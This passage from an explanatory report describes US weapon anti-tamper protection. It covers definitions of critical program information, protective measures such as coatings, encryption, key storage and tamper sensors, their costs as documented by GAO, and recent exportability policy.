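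In November 2022, Woods proposed a new term for the anti-tamper community, "Technology Advantage Elements". It would cover only technology that was physically on the weapon or its support equipment, gave US forces an advantage, and could be compromised by reverse engineering. Officials elsewhere could keep using CPI in a broader sense. The narrower term would have made it clearer to engineers what to protect, but it would also have added another label to a field that already had too many.

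By October 2023, Woods instead wanted a single overarching definition of CPI, close to the 2015 wording, with adjectives to distinguish particular kinds. He reported that more than 100 Pentagon and service documents used the term. He also argued that CPI exists from the start of a program and needs protection on the contractor's computers long before it goes into a missile.

Woods illustrated this with a programmable chip. During development, the same sensitive code may be on an engineer's computer, on the device that loads it and on the chip. All three copies are CPI, but only the one on the chip, which goes into the weapon, is a candidate for anti-tamper. Woods called that copy "resident" CPI. Cybersecurity and guards would have to protect the other two copies.

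The 2023 approach makes it easier to track a secret from research to use in combat. It would also have added a requirement, missing from the 2015 instruction, to recheck critical program information (CPI) and remove items that no longer qualify. But several offices would have to align their policies with a shared definition, whereas the 2022 proposal mostly required agreement within the anti-tamper community.

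The main instruction had not changed as of September 2026, when the Department of Defense's official list still showed the 2015 version with its 2020 amendment. The department reissued the instruction on special access programs in September 2024, but the list gives only titles and dates, so it doesn't show whether the definition in that document changed.

The executive agent has published new technical guidance, the AT Framework, with a list of components and answers to common questions. *Anti-Tamper Framework Training*, the agent's web page for courses held in 2025, describes a case study in which students apply the framework to a fictional system during its development, but it does not explain how the framework rates CPI. DAU's account of the rating relies on version 2.1 of the agent's earlier guidelines, so programs may already use a somewhat different method.

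## Choosing and combining protective layers

Once a program's staff know which items to protect and how strongly, its engineers choose the measures. Officials have publicly acknowledged several general kinds. Published research explains the physics behind most of them, because banks and satellite-television companies also have to protect devices held by strangers, some of whom want to break in. Commercial devices therefore illustrate the principles well, but they don't show how any particular weapon is protected, and a missile may use very different versions of the same ideas.

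### Deter, impede, detect, respond

Department of Defense policy is to deter, impede, detect and respond to the exploitation of critical program information. The department's 2022 guidebook uses "delay" and "react" instead of "impede" and "respond", apparently with the same meaning.

Deterrence is meant to work before anyone touches the weapon. The Department of Defense's website calls it an "initial effort to discourage potential exploitation". Deterrence may be one reason US officials admit that weapons contain anti-tamper measures. A buyer who expects the United States to discover tampering has to consider losing spare parts and future sales. A hostile state with a captured missile has no such relationship to lose, so it will give up only if it expects tampering to fail or cost too much.

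Hidden marks in software can also deter a buyer from leaking it. Bryant, Atallah and Stytz (2004), in *A Survey of Anti-Tamper Technologies*, describe "fingerprinting", which puts a different mark in each copy so that the owner can trace a leaked copy to the customer who had it. But someone with two differently marked copies can compare them and may be able to produce a third with neither mark. Atallah co-founded Arxan, which sold software protection, and Bryant worked there, so both had a commercial interest in the subject, though they are frank about the weaknesses of each method.

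Coatings and encryption impede tampering by making it slower and more expensive. They need no power or sensors while the missile sits in storage.

Tamper detection is less useful on its own, because nobody working for the United States will hear an alarm in a foreign depot. It helps only if the device itself responds to the intrusion or keeps evidence for a later inspector.

The response to tampering is usually automatic, such as erasing a key, but it can also be political. Under the 2015 directive, the executive agent identifies tamper events, and the Under Secretary for Policy may change the department's international policy in response. A political response requires the United States to learn of the tampering, which may never happen if the adversary keeps the missile.

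An automatic response to tampering protects much better against a loss in combat than against a dishonest buyer with a full depot. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to open a missile has a one-in-five chance of getting past the sensors, and that a failed attempt destroys the secret inside. Someone with a single crashed missile will probably fail. A buyer with 200 would need five missiles on average, and probably fewer because the engineers would learn from each failure.

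### Coatings and encrypted software

Huber and Scott's 1999 list of techniques begins with thin, opaque coatings that resist etching, the chemical process engineers use to strip a chip layer by layer. The coating hides the circuit and bonds to it, so removing the coating tends to ruin the circuit. This protects the design of a custom chip and any data stored on it.

*Tamper Resistance*, a chapter in a security engineering textbook (Anderson, 2020), describes commercial chips coated with silicon carbide or boron nitride. These materials are very hard, so an attacker with an ion-beam tool must work slowly or risk damaging the chip with a build-up of electric charge. The National Security Agency's museum in Maryland displays coated chips.

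A coating does not react to an attack, so a patient adversary can practice on one chip after another. Many commercial devices sit in a block of hard epoxy that is supposed to make anyone scraping it away break the components, but Anderson writes that removing it without damaging them takes only patience. A coating on the front of a chip also does not stop an attack from the back, which researchers have learned to carry out. The coating must also not interfere with the chip, which GAO found was difficult for some weapon programs.

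Engineers can also make the circuit itself hard to follow by scattering its parts so that they look randomly placed. This raises the price of copying, but a government that wants to defeat a missile may still be able to afford it. According to Anderson, laboratories in China charged about 30 cents to reverse engineer each logic gate, the basic unit of a digital circuit. A typical smartcard, the kind of chip found in a bank card, has about 100,000 gates and would cost about $30,000 to reverse engineer. A chip with ten million gates would cost about $3 million at the same rate.

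Encryption scrambles software and data so that someone who copies a memory chip's contents gets nonsense. But a processor can't run scrambled instructions, so the missile has to decrypt its software before using it, and a readable version exists somewhere inside the missile while the software runs.

A program can reduce this exposure by decrypting each piece of code just before running it and leaving the rest encrypted. No single copy of the memory then reveals the whole program, but Bryant and colleagues point out that an attacker can take many copies and piece them together. Constant decryption also takes time, and a missile's computer may have little to spare while the missile is chasing a target.

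Two software methods, obfuscation and guards, can make the readable version less useful to an attacker. Obfuscation rewrites code so that it does the same job but is very hard for a person to follow, for example by splitting up its data or adding branches that never run. It can delay a determined attacker but not stop one, and theorists have proved that some programs cannot be completely obfuscated. Guards are small pieces of code that check whether anyone has changed the program, and they can also check one another. A guard may repair the change or make the program fail. Bryant and colleagues recommend that it wait before doing either, because an immediate crash makes its cause easier for an attacker to find.

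### Where to keep the key

Modern encryption is so strong that few attackers try to guess the key. Huber and Scott reproduce estimates from a 1997 newspaper article that a computer would need 35 hours to find a 56-bit key, 70,000 years to find an 80-bit key and 10<sup>19</sup> years to find a 128-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Computers have since become much faster, but guessing a 128-bit key would still take far too long to be practical.

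An adversary who has the missile doesn't need to guess the encryption key. The missile must decrypt its own software in flight, so when it is ready to fire it has to contain the key or some means of producing it. Encryption therefore lets engineers hide a short key instead of a large program. A few bytes are easier to shield and much quicker to erase, but engineers still need a safe place to keep them.

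The simplest place to keep a key is a chip's permanent memory, which retains it without a battery through years of storage. But the key also remains there after an attacker cuts the power, so the attacker can take as long as necessary to extract it. Anderson reports that in 2016 researchers found out how to read such memory directly with an electron microscope, and that they can now recover the contents of a typical smartcard with perhaps half a dozen errors.

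Another choice is memory that holds the key only while it has power. This suits a device with tamper sensors, because cutting the power erases the key. But a missile in storage would need a battery that lasts as long as the missile or that someone can safely replace.

The crew could instead load the key shortly before use. Armed forces have long used a portable device called a fill gun to put keys into radios and other equipment. A thief who took a missile from the depot without the fill gun would not get the key. The method does little against the buyer, though, because its crews need the fill gun to fight. If American staff kept the fill gun, the buyer could not fire its missiles without American help, and few governments would want to buy a weapon on those terms.

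Many commercial chips avoid storing a key by deriving one from their own manufacturing variations, using what engineers call a physical unclonable function. When some kinds of memory cell receive power, each settles at zero or one depending on tiny differences between its transistors, so every chip produces a different pattern. The pattern varies slightly each time, but error-correcting software turns it into the same key. While the power is off, the key isn't written anywhere for an attacker to read.

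Oliver and Fritz Kömmerling proposed a more ambitious version in 2000. They would mix metal fibers into a chip's packaging and derive the key from the package's measured properties. Drilling through the package would change those properties and destroy the key.

Physical unclonable functions also have weaknesses. An attacker can try to capture the key when the chip reads it for use. The functions also depend on random differences that chip factories work hard to eliminate, so an improvement in manufacturing could suddenly make a design insecure. Anderson is skeptical of much of the marketing but accepts that a physical unclonable function can at least force an attacker to do more than read the memory.

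A program also has to decide how many weapons should share a key. Using the same key in every missile makes maintenance simple, but an adversary who extracts it from one missile can unlock them all. Satellite-television companies often put the same secret in every subscriber's card, so pirates who broke one card could sell copies to thousands of people.

Giving each missile its own key limits the damage from alteration, because someone who wants to change the software in 200 missiles has to get into each of them. Separate keys protect a secret algorithm much less, because if all 200 missiles run the same software, an enemy has to decrypt only one copy to learn how to jam the rest. Each weapon's anti-tamper plan includes a key management plan where one applies, which would presumably specify whether keys are shared or separate.

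### Sensors, erasure and self-destruction

Tamper-sensing enclosures developed furthest in banking. Banks keep the keys that protect customers' PINs in hardware security modules, small computers inside strong metal cases. In early models, the power supply for the key memory ran through switches on the lid, so opening the case erased the keys. Attackers could avoid the switches by cutting through the side.

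Manufacturers then surrounded the electronics with sensors. The IBM 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, had a thin plastic membrane containing four overlapping zigzag conductors. IBM embedded the membrane in a chemically similar material, so an attacker cutting into the module would have trouble finding the conductors before breaking one. Anderson and his students tried to break the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 but never found a way through its hardware.

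An enclosure like this protects everything inside it, including information passing between chips, which a coating on one chip cannot protect. But the sensors work only while they have power. Anderson describes similar meshes on the surface of smartcards, which check for damage when the card is switched on. An attacker can get through an unpowered mesh fairly easily with equipment that many university laboratories rent out for about $100 an hour.

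Erasing a key is difficult because memory can retain traces of it. One bank module had used the same master keys for years. After it lost them, about 90 percent of the memory cells that had held them returned to their old values when someone restored the power, which was enough to reconstruct the keys. Cold also makes memory contents fade more slowly, so the better modules have temperature alarms as well as sensors that detect cutting and drilling.

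A further measure is self-destruction. Huber and Scott describe components that damage themselves beyond reconstruction after use or when exposed to certain conditions. One American cipher machine of the Second World War came with charges of thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel. According to Anderson, some military devices, which he does not identify, still use thermite. The manufacturer seals a memory chip in a steel can with just enough thermite to destroy the chip without letting gas escape.

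Physical destruction avoids the problem of leftover traces and, unlike erasing a key, can protect a chip whose circuit is itself the secret. But it is permanent, so the depot has to replace a chip that was melted by mistake. If a device only erases its key by mistake, an authorized depot may be able to load a new one.

### False alarms, repairs and safety

Any sensor that can detect a careful attacker will sometimes react to something harmless. Engineers can make it less sensitive, but it will then miss more attacks. Vibration, power surges and electromagnetic interference all cause false alarms, but Anderson considers temperature the worst problem. The cold that helps an attacker preserve a memory chip's contents also occurs in aircraft holds, which can reach −40°C. He and his colleagues bought security modules on eBay that had apparently erased themselves during shipping. Military equipment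 has to work between −55°C and 155°C, so its makers can rely even less on extreme temperature as a sign of attack.

Small error rates add up over a weapon's life. Suppose each of 1,000 missiles has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm every year. After twenty years, about 180 of them will have had at least one. If each alarm erases the guidance software's key and nobody notices, the buyer may go to war with about 180 missiles that don't work. Program managers who worry more about failure in combat than about reverse engineering could reasonably choose a less sensitive sensor, or one that only records the event.

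The delayed failures that Bryant and colleagues recommend for software would be especially risky in a weapon. A word processor that gives subtly wrong results after tampering inconveniences someone using a pirated copy, but if a missile's tamper detection gave a false alarm, the same kind of failure could make it miss its target and hit something else. A weapon's designers would probably prefer that it refuse to launch.

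Repairs create another conflict, because technicians have legitimate reasons to open the case. Huber and Scott warn that it may be difficult to remove a cover at a repair depot "if an explosive is primed and ready to erupt". Technicians need a way to disarm the device, and a dishonest technician can misuse that method.

Banks found that maintenance made their early security modules vulnerable, because an engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, manufacturers had moved the batteries and other replaceable parts outside the protected core, so engineers no longer needed to open it. A weapon program can do the same if the parts most likely to fail are not the secret ones. If a sealed part fails, the buyer may have to return it to the United States or wait for an American team, and will have fewer working weapons in the meantime.

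Banks also tried dividing each master key between two or three people so that no one could use it alone. Managers often gave all the pieces to the visiting engineer to save themselves the trouble. Staff at foreign depots could easily develop the same habit, particularly in wartime, so a protection scheme that depends on careful local staff may be weaker in practice than in design.

### Reduced versions and American guards

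The surest way to keep a buyer from extracting a secret is to leave it out of the exported weapon. The Department of Defense's 2022 guidebook lists removing technologies or capabilities as one measure for export versions, particularly where US law forbids their export. Officials call this "differential capability". An export missile might have an older seeker or lack the software that defeats a particular jammer.

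The buyer of a less capable export version may look for another supplier. The manufacturer has to design, test and maintain two versions, and allied forces may find it harder to fight together if their equipment works differently. The export version may also still contain sensitive technology, as the Sidewinders supplied to Taiwan in 1958 showed. In its budget request for fiscal year 2018, the Department of Defense therefore described export versions as needing both anti-tamper protection and differential capability.

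A manufacturer can remove a feature from an exported weapon or only switch it off. Switching it off is cheaper, since every customer can receive the same hardware and software, but the weapon still contains the secret, and its buyer has a strong reason to look for it. Tesla sold some electric cars whose batteries could store more energy than their owners had paid to use, and in 2017 it temporarily unlocked the extra capacity so that drivers could escape a hurricane. Software sellers also disable features in demonstration and export versions, and Bryant and colleagues list turning those features back on as a common aim of attackers.

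When engineers can't remove a technology or protect it inside the weapon, the United States can send people to guard it. In 2004, GAO described a program that needed advanced protection for miniature internal components. The technique was due in 2002 but had slipped to 2006, and program officials weren't sure it would suit their system even then. The Pentagon let the program rely instead on US military personnel, who would lock the unit in a protected room whenever it was in a foreign country.

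A much larger example is Pakistan, which operates American F-16 fighters armed with AMRAAM air-to-air missiles. Congress required round-the-clock monitoring of the advanced F-16s and their missiles as a condition of the original sale. *Pakistan*, a 2019 notice of a proposed arms sale, put the cost of continuing support for the program, including the American security team, at $125 million.

Guards can protect any technology without changes to its design, and can notice suspicious behavior that no sensor would recognize. But Pentagon officials told GAO that physical security can be less reliable than anti-tamper protection. Guards need the host government's permission to stay, and they would probably have to leave during a revolution or a serious political dispute, when the equipment most needs protection. They also can't accompany a missile into combat. Guards are therefore better suited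 to equipment that stays in one place than to weapons the buyer expects to fire.

### Adding up the layers

No single measure covers every kind of attack, so engineers combine several. GAO gives the example of encrypted data on a chip under a protective coating. An adversary has to get through the coating without destroying the chip and then decrypt the data.

How much time extra layers add depends on whether an adversary must defeat them one after another. For the hypothetical missile with the secret seeker algorithm, suppose an adversary needs 12 months to open the enclosure without setting off its sensors, 6 months to get through the chip's coating, and 18 months to recover the decrypted software. If each task must be finished before the next can start, the protection lasts 12 + 6 + 18 = 36 months.

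If an adversary can extract the copy of the algorithm in the missile's test set in four months, the algorithm is safe for only four months, however well the missile itself protects it. Engineers calculate the strength of the whole design by adding up the time needed to defeat the successive layers on each possible route, then taking the lowest total.

| Invented situation | Time to get the algorithm |
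|---|---|
| Missile only, one layer after another | 36 months |
| Missile only, three teams working on all layers at once | 18 months |
| Missile plus a weakly protected test set | 4 months |
| Same, after doubling the missile's 18-month software layer | 4 months |
| Same, after strengthening the test set to 30 months instead | 30 months |

Three teams could work at once if the adversary had several missiles, or could buy the same kind of chip elsewhere and practice on it. Defeating all the layers would then take only as long as defeating the slowest one. To make the times add up, engineers have to design each layer so that an adversary can't usefully study it until the previous one is defeated. They also have to make sure the layers don't share a weakness. If the same key disarmed the sensors and decrypted the software, an adversary who found it would get past both layers.

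The table also shows that doubling the software layer would waste money while the test set remained weak. Huber and Scott make the same point with an old saying about putting a special lock on the front door and forgetting the back gate.

After failing to defeat the hardware of the IBM 4758 security module, Anderson and a colleague found that a programmer with access to the bank's computer could make the module reveal PINs or keys by sending it a series of permitted commands. This didn't trigger the tamper sensors because it involved no physical tampering. A missile's maintenance connector might offer a similar route if the designers considered only attackers who cut open the case.

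Real estimates are much less certain than 12, 6 and 18 months. They depend on the adversary's skill and equipment, and they fall as methods improve. In 2007 Anderson thought breaking a good smartcard could take a year and more than a million dollars, with no guarantee of success. By 2019 he expected the cost of cloning one to drop to tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps eventually to a few thousand. Later attacks are also easier once one has succeeded. An adversary who spent three years getting into one missile might open the next in weeks, so the layers would delay the loss of the secret by 36 months but would not protect each missile for that long.

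### Keeping the methods secret

In 2004 the Pentagon had a classified database describing its anti-tamper techniques, and the Air Force's laboratory was developing a system to rate their value. The database was available to program managers but not to foreign buyers or independent researchers.

Huber and Scott argue for secrecy because many techniques are easier to defeat once an adversary knows about them. Their argument is most convincing when the adversary has few weapons to study. Someone who opens a captured missile without knowing where its sensors are may erase the key and lose their only chance. With a description of the sensors, they could plan a way around them. A leak could also affect many weapons at once, since Huber and Scott encourage programs to reuse existing techniques. The Pentagon can't quickly replace parts in thousands of missiles that belong to other countries.

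In Anderson's account of the smartcard industry, however, secrecy did not prevent successful attacks. Manufacturers kept their chip designs secret, vetted their staff and made customers sign confidentiality agreements. Yet almost none of the successful attacks used inside information, and most began with an ordinary card that the attacker had bought. The early cards were weak because manufacturers had not seriously tried to break them. IBM, by contrast, published a good deal about how its security modules worked. Outside researchers found flaws and usually told the company before announcing them, which helped to improve the product.

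The US government had a similar experience with the Clipper chip, which it introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while allowing the FBI to decrypt them. The chip used a secret cipher, and its supporters said its tamper protection could withstand a "very sophisticated, well funded adversary". Anderson repeatedly tried and failed to get a sample. Almost as soon as the chip was on the market, the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use it that shut the FBI out. The code meant to prevent this was only 16 bits long, so a computer could try the 65,536 possible codes until one worked, and Blaze didn't need to defeat the tamper protection. Outside reviewers might well have caught the mistake earlier if they had seen the design.

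The case for secrecy is stronger for weapons than for smartcards. Anyone can buy a bank card, but few people can get a missile to practice on. A bank can also replace its customers' cards within weeks of learning about a flaw, while a published flaw in a missile might remain for years. But the adversaries who matter most are states that may have both the missile and a good laboratory. They will eventually work out its protection, and secrecy will then hide the flaws only from friendly researchers who might have reported them.

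The case for secrecy is weakest for encryption. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Publishing a cipher lets many experts test it, and a user whose key leaks can choose another. A sensor or coating has no key to change and works partly by surprise, so there is more reason to conceal its location and how it works. Engineers should still be careful about relying on surprise. If 12 of the invented missile's 36 months of protection depend on the adversary not knowing about the sensors, one spy could reduce the protection to 24 months.

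In place of public scrutiny, the Pentagon relies on evaluators who hold security clearances and work outside the weapon's program. They can find flaws without revealing them to an adversary, but only if they attack the design as hard as an enemy would. Some smartcard buyers, including Visa, began requiring such attacks in the late 1990s. Anderson writes that manufacturers still had every reason to choose the most lenient laboratory.

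## What protection costs and when to design it in

A program pays for anti-tamper protection once when engineers design and test it, and again for each weapon built with it. Most programs pay from their existing budgets, though one that GAO contacted for its 2004 review had money from Congress specifically for anti-tamper.

### GAO's figures and a newer one

The 2004 review has the most detailed public figures. GAO did not name the programs.

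| Program | Estimated cost of protection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade with a protected receiver | $31 million, a 10 percent rise in total unit cost | The largest buyer might have to order fewer |
| Program short of funds | $56 million, a 10 percent budget increase | No protection until separate money arrived |
| Program with a contract change | $12.5 million, plus perhaps $3,372 per unit | Contributed to a six-month delay |
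| Program with two critical technologies | $87 million, about half of it for testing | Perhaps five years of work, and only if the weapon got export approval |
| International program | No estimate yet | 60 days' delay so far, waiting for the estimate |

GAO does not say how many units the $31 million increase covers, but it is presumably for the whole purchase, since a new receiver is unlikely to add that much to the cost of a single weapon. Officials worried that the service buying the most units could no longer afford as many as it had planned. The protection is meant to preserve American forces' advantage, but its cost may leave them with fewer weapons.

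In the third program, the contractor first estimated a cost of $35 million. The program office rejected some of the proposed techniques and cut the cost by almost two-thirds. Outsiders cannot tell whether the office removed padding or gave up protection that the weapon needed. Contractors have a reason to propose more protection, while program managers with tight budgets have a reason to buy less.

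Officials told GAO that anti-tamper protection can cost much more in international programs, partly because the American and foreign versions of a weapon may need different techniques.

These figures are more than twenty years old, and general inflation alone would make them much higher today. Most were estimates, and program officials found anti-tamper costs hard to separate from other development and production costs. The Pentagon had not collected cost data systematically. The two programs that reported 10 percent are too few to support a rule of thumb.

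A newer estimate is much larger but vaguer. *FMS Modernization* (2022), which the Aerospace Industries Association compiled with two other trade associations, describes the cost of making a weapon exportable as "often reaching hundreds of millions of dollars" and says this expense has stopped the export of numerous older systems. Exportability covers more than anti-tamper, including the design of reduced export versions. The associations gave no breakdown by program, and they wanted the government to share more of the cost. They also complained that the Pentagon still had no central way to track anti-tamper plans and costs, so the department may not have had a reliable total.

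### Cost per weapon and per year

In the program with the $12.5 million contract, the cost of protecting each weapon depends heavily on the number of weapons, which GAO doesn't give. The government and contractor had not yet agreed on the unit price. If the estimate of $3,372 was right, protecting each weapon would cost that amount plus an equal share of the $12.5 million.

| Weapons protected | Share of fixed cost | Unit cost | Total per weapon |
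|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $125,000 | $3,372 | $128,372 |
| 1,000 | $12,500 | $3,372 | $15,872 |
| 10,000 | $1,250 | $3,372 | $4,622 |

If a program protected only its exports and sold 100 missiles to a single buyer, it would have to add about $128,000 to the price of each. Protecting 10,000 missiles would spread the fixed cost and lower the cost per missile to about $4,600, but it would raise the program's total cost from about $13 million to $46 million. Most of the extra money would protect missiles that the United States keeps. Whether it is well spent depends on how likely US forces are to lose some of them.

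Cost per weapon leaves out how long the protection lasts. Huber and Scott's hypothetical $10 million investment costs $2 million a year if it buys five years of protection and $1 million a year if it buys ten. But only the years in which the secret still matters should count. If commercial chips overtake the protected chip after three years, the five-year protection costs $3.3 million per useful year.

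Outsiders can't apply this test to the programs GAO reviewed, because the review gives the cost of the protection but not how long it was supposed to last. They therefore can't tell whether the $87 million was well spent.

### Protection that broke the weapon

Some programs paid for protection that didn't work, or that stopped the weapon from working. In one of GAO's cases, the team applying a protective coating did not coordinate with the teams working on the rest of the system. The coating caused malfunctions, which the program did not discover until just before production. The program office got a temporary waiver to run an early development test without the coating. This kept the test on schedule, but the program could not learn from it how the weapon would perform with its protection in place.

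Another program wanted to copy the techniques of a similar program but could not. It tried a general-purpose coating instead, and the system malfunctioned. The program office asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's remedy melted key components. The contractor finally developed a new coating and other protective methods for that system, and these worked.

Huber and Scott advised engineers to look for an existing technique before inventing a new one. That is sensible, but this case shows that a technique can work well in one weapon and fail in a similar one. In 2001, the Pentagon awarded several contracts to encourage new techniques. According to the executive agent, the contractors produced concepts that each program would have to develop further for its own system.

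A program that plans to use an unfinished technique also depends on the schedule of the people developing it. The general-purpose technique for protecting miniature components, for example, slipped from 2002 to 2006. The delay left American personnel guarding the equipment, and the program's own engineers could do little to shorten it.

### Why late protection costs more

Huber and Scott report that adding anti-tamper after engineers have frozen a weapon's design is "extremely expensive", even when the technique itself is not. A sensor enclosure takes up space and needs power, and encryption uses processing time. Engineers who know this at the start can leave room in the casing and choose a faster processor. If they learn it after the design is finished, they may have to move other parts, which can affect the weapon's weight, balance or cooling, and then repeat tests the weapon has already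 passed.

Adding protection late also means that weapons that have already left the factory stay unprotected unless the program recalls and modifies them. An adversary who gets an unprotected one may learn everything that the protection on later ones was meant to hide.

GAO's cases fit this explanation, since several of the programs with large cost increases or delays did not try to add protection until development or later. But GAO had no similar programs that started early to compare them with, and the policy was only four years old when GAO did its interviews. The cases therefore show that late protection was expensive, but not how much an early start would have saved. Pentagon officials agreed that starting early was cheaper, as did an official whose program had added protection during production.

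### Why managers wait for a buyer

Program managers can have good reasons to wait even if they know that adding protection later costs more. Suppose that protecting a missile would cost $10 million at the start of development or $30 million later, and that there is a 20 percent chance that a foreign government will ever want to buy it. If the manager counts only exports, waiting costs an average of $6 million (20 percent of $30 million), and it remains cheaper than protecting the missile early as long as the chance of a sale is below one in three. The manager will also probably have moved to another job by the time the $30 million is due.

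A cheaper compromise is to study the problem early and leave room for protection in the design. If that costs $1 million and cuts the later bill to $15 million, the average cost falls to $4 million. These invented numbers show why doing nothing can be a mistake even when a manager reasonably refuses to pay for full protection at the start.

The Pentagon's early rules also made it easier to delay anti-tamper protection. Guidelines from 2000 did not require it in programs that were past the design phase or in full production, unless the milestone decision authority decided otherwise. The department could also waive the requirement for programs with a compelling reason. The program with an interim waiver, which planned to add protection only if it got export approval, had just received permission to begin development when the policy came out. Its officials believed it was already too late, although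 changes at that stage should have been much cheaper than during production.

Exempting weapons with finished designs saves money where protection would cost the most. But foreign governments can order those weapons soonest, so the Pentagon may face the full cost of late protection as soon as a buyer appears.

Waiting for a foreign buyer before adding anti-tamper protection makes less sense when US forces are likely to lose the weapon in operations. One program's manager thought the policy covered only classified technology, yet the program had lost an estimated 30 systems in military operations. The Pentagon had also reported that its technology was a target for reverse engineering. An adversary may have had the hardware long before any foreign customer did.

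Huber and Scott thought that many managers would ignore anti-tamper unless a directive or a weapon's formal requirements required them to consider it. In 2004, GAO recommended that programs identify the techniques they needed and their cost early in a weapon's life. The Pentagon agreed, but its agreement did not include funding for managers.

### The Defense Exportability Features program

The U.S. Congress tried to address the cost of protection in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011, which created a pilot program to design technology protection into weapons during research and development. According to *Defense Exportability Features*, the Defense Department's public page on the program, the services nominated weapon programs and the Pentagon's international cooperation office chose among them. A chosen program could request money for a feasibility study and then for design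 work. The Pentagon hoped to show that building in protection from the start would reduce costs and allow foreign sales sooner.

In fiscal year 2012 Congress required companies to pay at least half the cost of any contract under the pilot. Three years later it let the Secretary of Defense set a different share. Congress made the program permanent in 2018, and the current law, the U.S. Code's *Technology protection features activities*, keeps the half share unless the Secretary finds good cause to change it. Since a 2021 amendment, the Secretary may let a company count its share as independent research and development. Companies can partly recover that spending through overhead charges on government contracts, so their real contribution may be less than half.

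The law originally limited the work to the research and development phase. In December 2024 Congress replaced that limit with the aim of increasing allies' military capability or making it easier for allied forces to operate together. The program can now apparently pay to add protection to an older weapon, the expensive work it was created to avoid. This helps if an ally needs the weapon soon, but it also gives managers less reason to plan ahead.

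The program was small for most of its life. HigherGov's *Defense Exportability Program* puts its funding at $3.6 million in 2014 and $1.5 million in 2019. Funding jumped to $55.3 million in 2022 and fell to $14.2 million in 2024. Funding from 2014 through 2021 totaled about $41 million, less than half of what one program told GAO it needed for two technologies. That amount could pay for studies and some design work, but not for protecting many weapons.

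The program has $500 million from the 2025 budget reconciliation law in fiscal year 2026, on top of a regular budget of $6.7 million, according to the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026). This is more than three times its combined funding from 2014 to 2025. The request for 2027 is only $5.9 million, but that does not necessarily mean the Pentagon has lost interest, because it can commit money from the reconciliation law until 30 September 2029, according to the Department of War's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan*.

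The Department of Defense originally planned to replenish the program's funds with charges on later foreign sales, according to an early budget document. In 2022 the trade associations were still asking for a permanent revolving fund, which suggests that this plan had not worked as intended.

There is little public evidence of what the program has achieved. Its recent projects include a detailed design for an exportable microwave weapon and studies of training software and ammunition, according to HigherGov. The Aerospace Industries Association and its partners complained that the money had often gone unspent or had made little difference to whether a weapon could be exported. They had an interest in a larger fund, but they were unlikely to have invented a complaint about underuse, since it would weaken their case for more money. The Pentagon's page lists the program's goals but gives no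 figures for savings or earlier sales.

### Exportability in the 2025 and 2026 reforms

By the time the large sum arrived, Pentagon acquisition rules already made designing for export the default. In 2022 the trade associations welcomed those rules as a potentially major change but called the results mixed. In December 2023 Congress gave the Pentagon a year to add export planning to its guidance for major weapon programs and for those using faster procurement routes. Congress also set a deadline of 22 December 2026 for guidance on protection plans, which list a weapon's critical technology. That guidance must require each plan to include a determination of whether the weapon is exportable.

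President Trump took up the same idea in an April 2025 executive order, *Reforming Foreign Defense Sales to Improve Speed and Accountability*, which gave officials 90 days to produce a plan to "secure exportability as a requirement in the early stages of the acquisition process". The order also called for officials to consolidate the approvals a sale needs. It responded to complaints from companies and foreign buyers about slow sales, according to Breaking Defense's *White House executive order aims to speed arm sales, cut red tape* (2025).

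A formal requirement would help with the problem Huber and Scott described, since managers would no longer be free to ignore exports, but it would not identify which weapons foreign governments are likely to buy. A second order, the White House's *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), signed in February, comes closer. It called for a catalog, within 120 days, of priority weapons that the United States will encourage allies to buy. It also required the services' acquisition chiefs to report to a new task force on what they are doing to "ensure exportability of identified priority systems".

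Listing a weapon in the catalog could make paying for protection at the start the cheapest choice. If a listing raised the invented missile's chance of a sale from 20 to 80 percent, the average cost of waiting would rise from $6 million to $24 million, compared with $10 million for protection at the start. Listing a weapon already in production would not avoid the cost of redesign, and it may add pressure to approve a sale before the protection is ready.

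The February order does not mention anti-tamper. It refers explicitly to technology security only once, in connection with buyers who want to pass American weapons to someone else. Other rules, including the anti-tamper directive, still apply, so the omission removes no protection. But the order measures success mainly by sales and production, and the Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* criticizes it for putting commercial goals above strategic ones. An acquisition chief who must report progress on exportability could make that progress by protecting a weapon well or by arguing that the weapon needs less protection.

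### What industry wants and the case for protection

The companies do not oppose early protection. In their 2022 paper, the trade associations said the Pentagon should stop treating foreign sales as a late addition to weapons designed only for American forces. They wanted the Pentagon, industry and likely buyers to agree at the outset on who would pay for exportability. They also wanted a formal way to settle disputes, since no one had clear authority to make the final decision. Most contributors were former government officials, so they probably knew the system well, but they were now speaking for companies that profit from sales.

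Their more controversial proposals would reduce or remove some protection. Under one, the Pentagon would regularly check whether a weapon still needs anti-tamper protection once the same technology is available abroad. Woods also wanted regular checks. The security objection is to letting protection expire automatically, because the secret may still help an enemy defeat the weapon.

The associations also suggested moving the anti-tamper executive agent and other offices that handle exportability under the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. One office could then follow a weapon from its first design to its export and settle arguments sooner. The risk is that the official who settles them would also be under pressure to complete sales. The Department of Defense has warned that haste is both expensive and bad for security. In its budget request for fiscal year 2018, it wrote that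 failing to plan export versions early leads to improvised sales late in production, with a higher risk that sensitive technology will be compromised.

The associations wanted the Pentagon to consider approving American weapons for close allies, such as Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, at an early milestone like the critical design review, to avoid further reviews and testing. This could save a lot of money if testing often takes half the anti-tamper budget, as one program GAO reviewed expected. These allies are also unlikely to take a missile apart to copy it, but they can still lose one in combat or to theft, and it may end up in hostile hands. A design review also comes too early to show whether the protection works in the finished weapon. The program whose coating caused malfunctions discovered the problem only when production was about to begin.

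## Testing protection against reverse engineering

The Pentagon calls its process for testing anti-tamper protection verification and validation, or V&V. Verification checks that the factory built the protection described in the anti-tamper plan, and validation checks that the protection resists the attacks it was designed to stop. The most direct way to validate the protection is to have skilled engineers try to break into the hardware.

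### What the tests have to show

Under its 2015 directive, the Department of Defense has evaluators determine how well the finished anti-tamper measures meet both "protection and performance requirements". The measures therefore have to keep attackers out without stopping the weapon from working.

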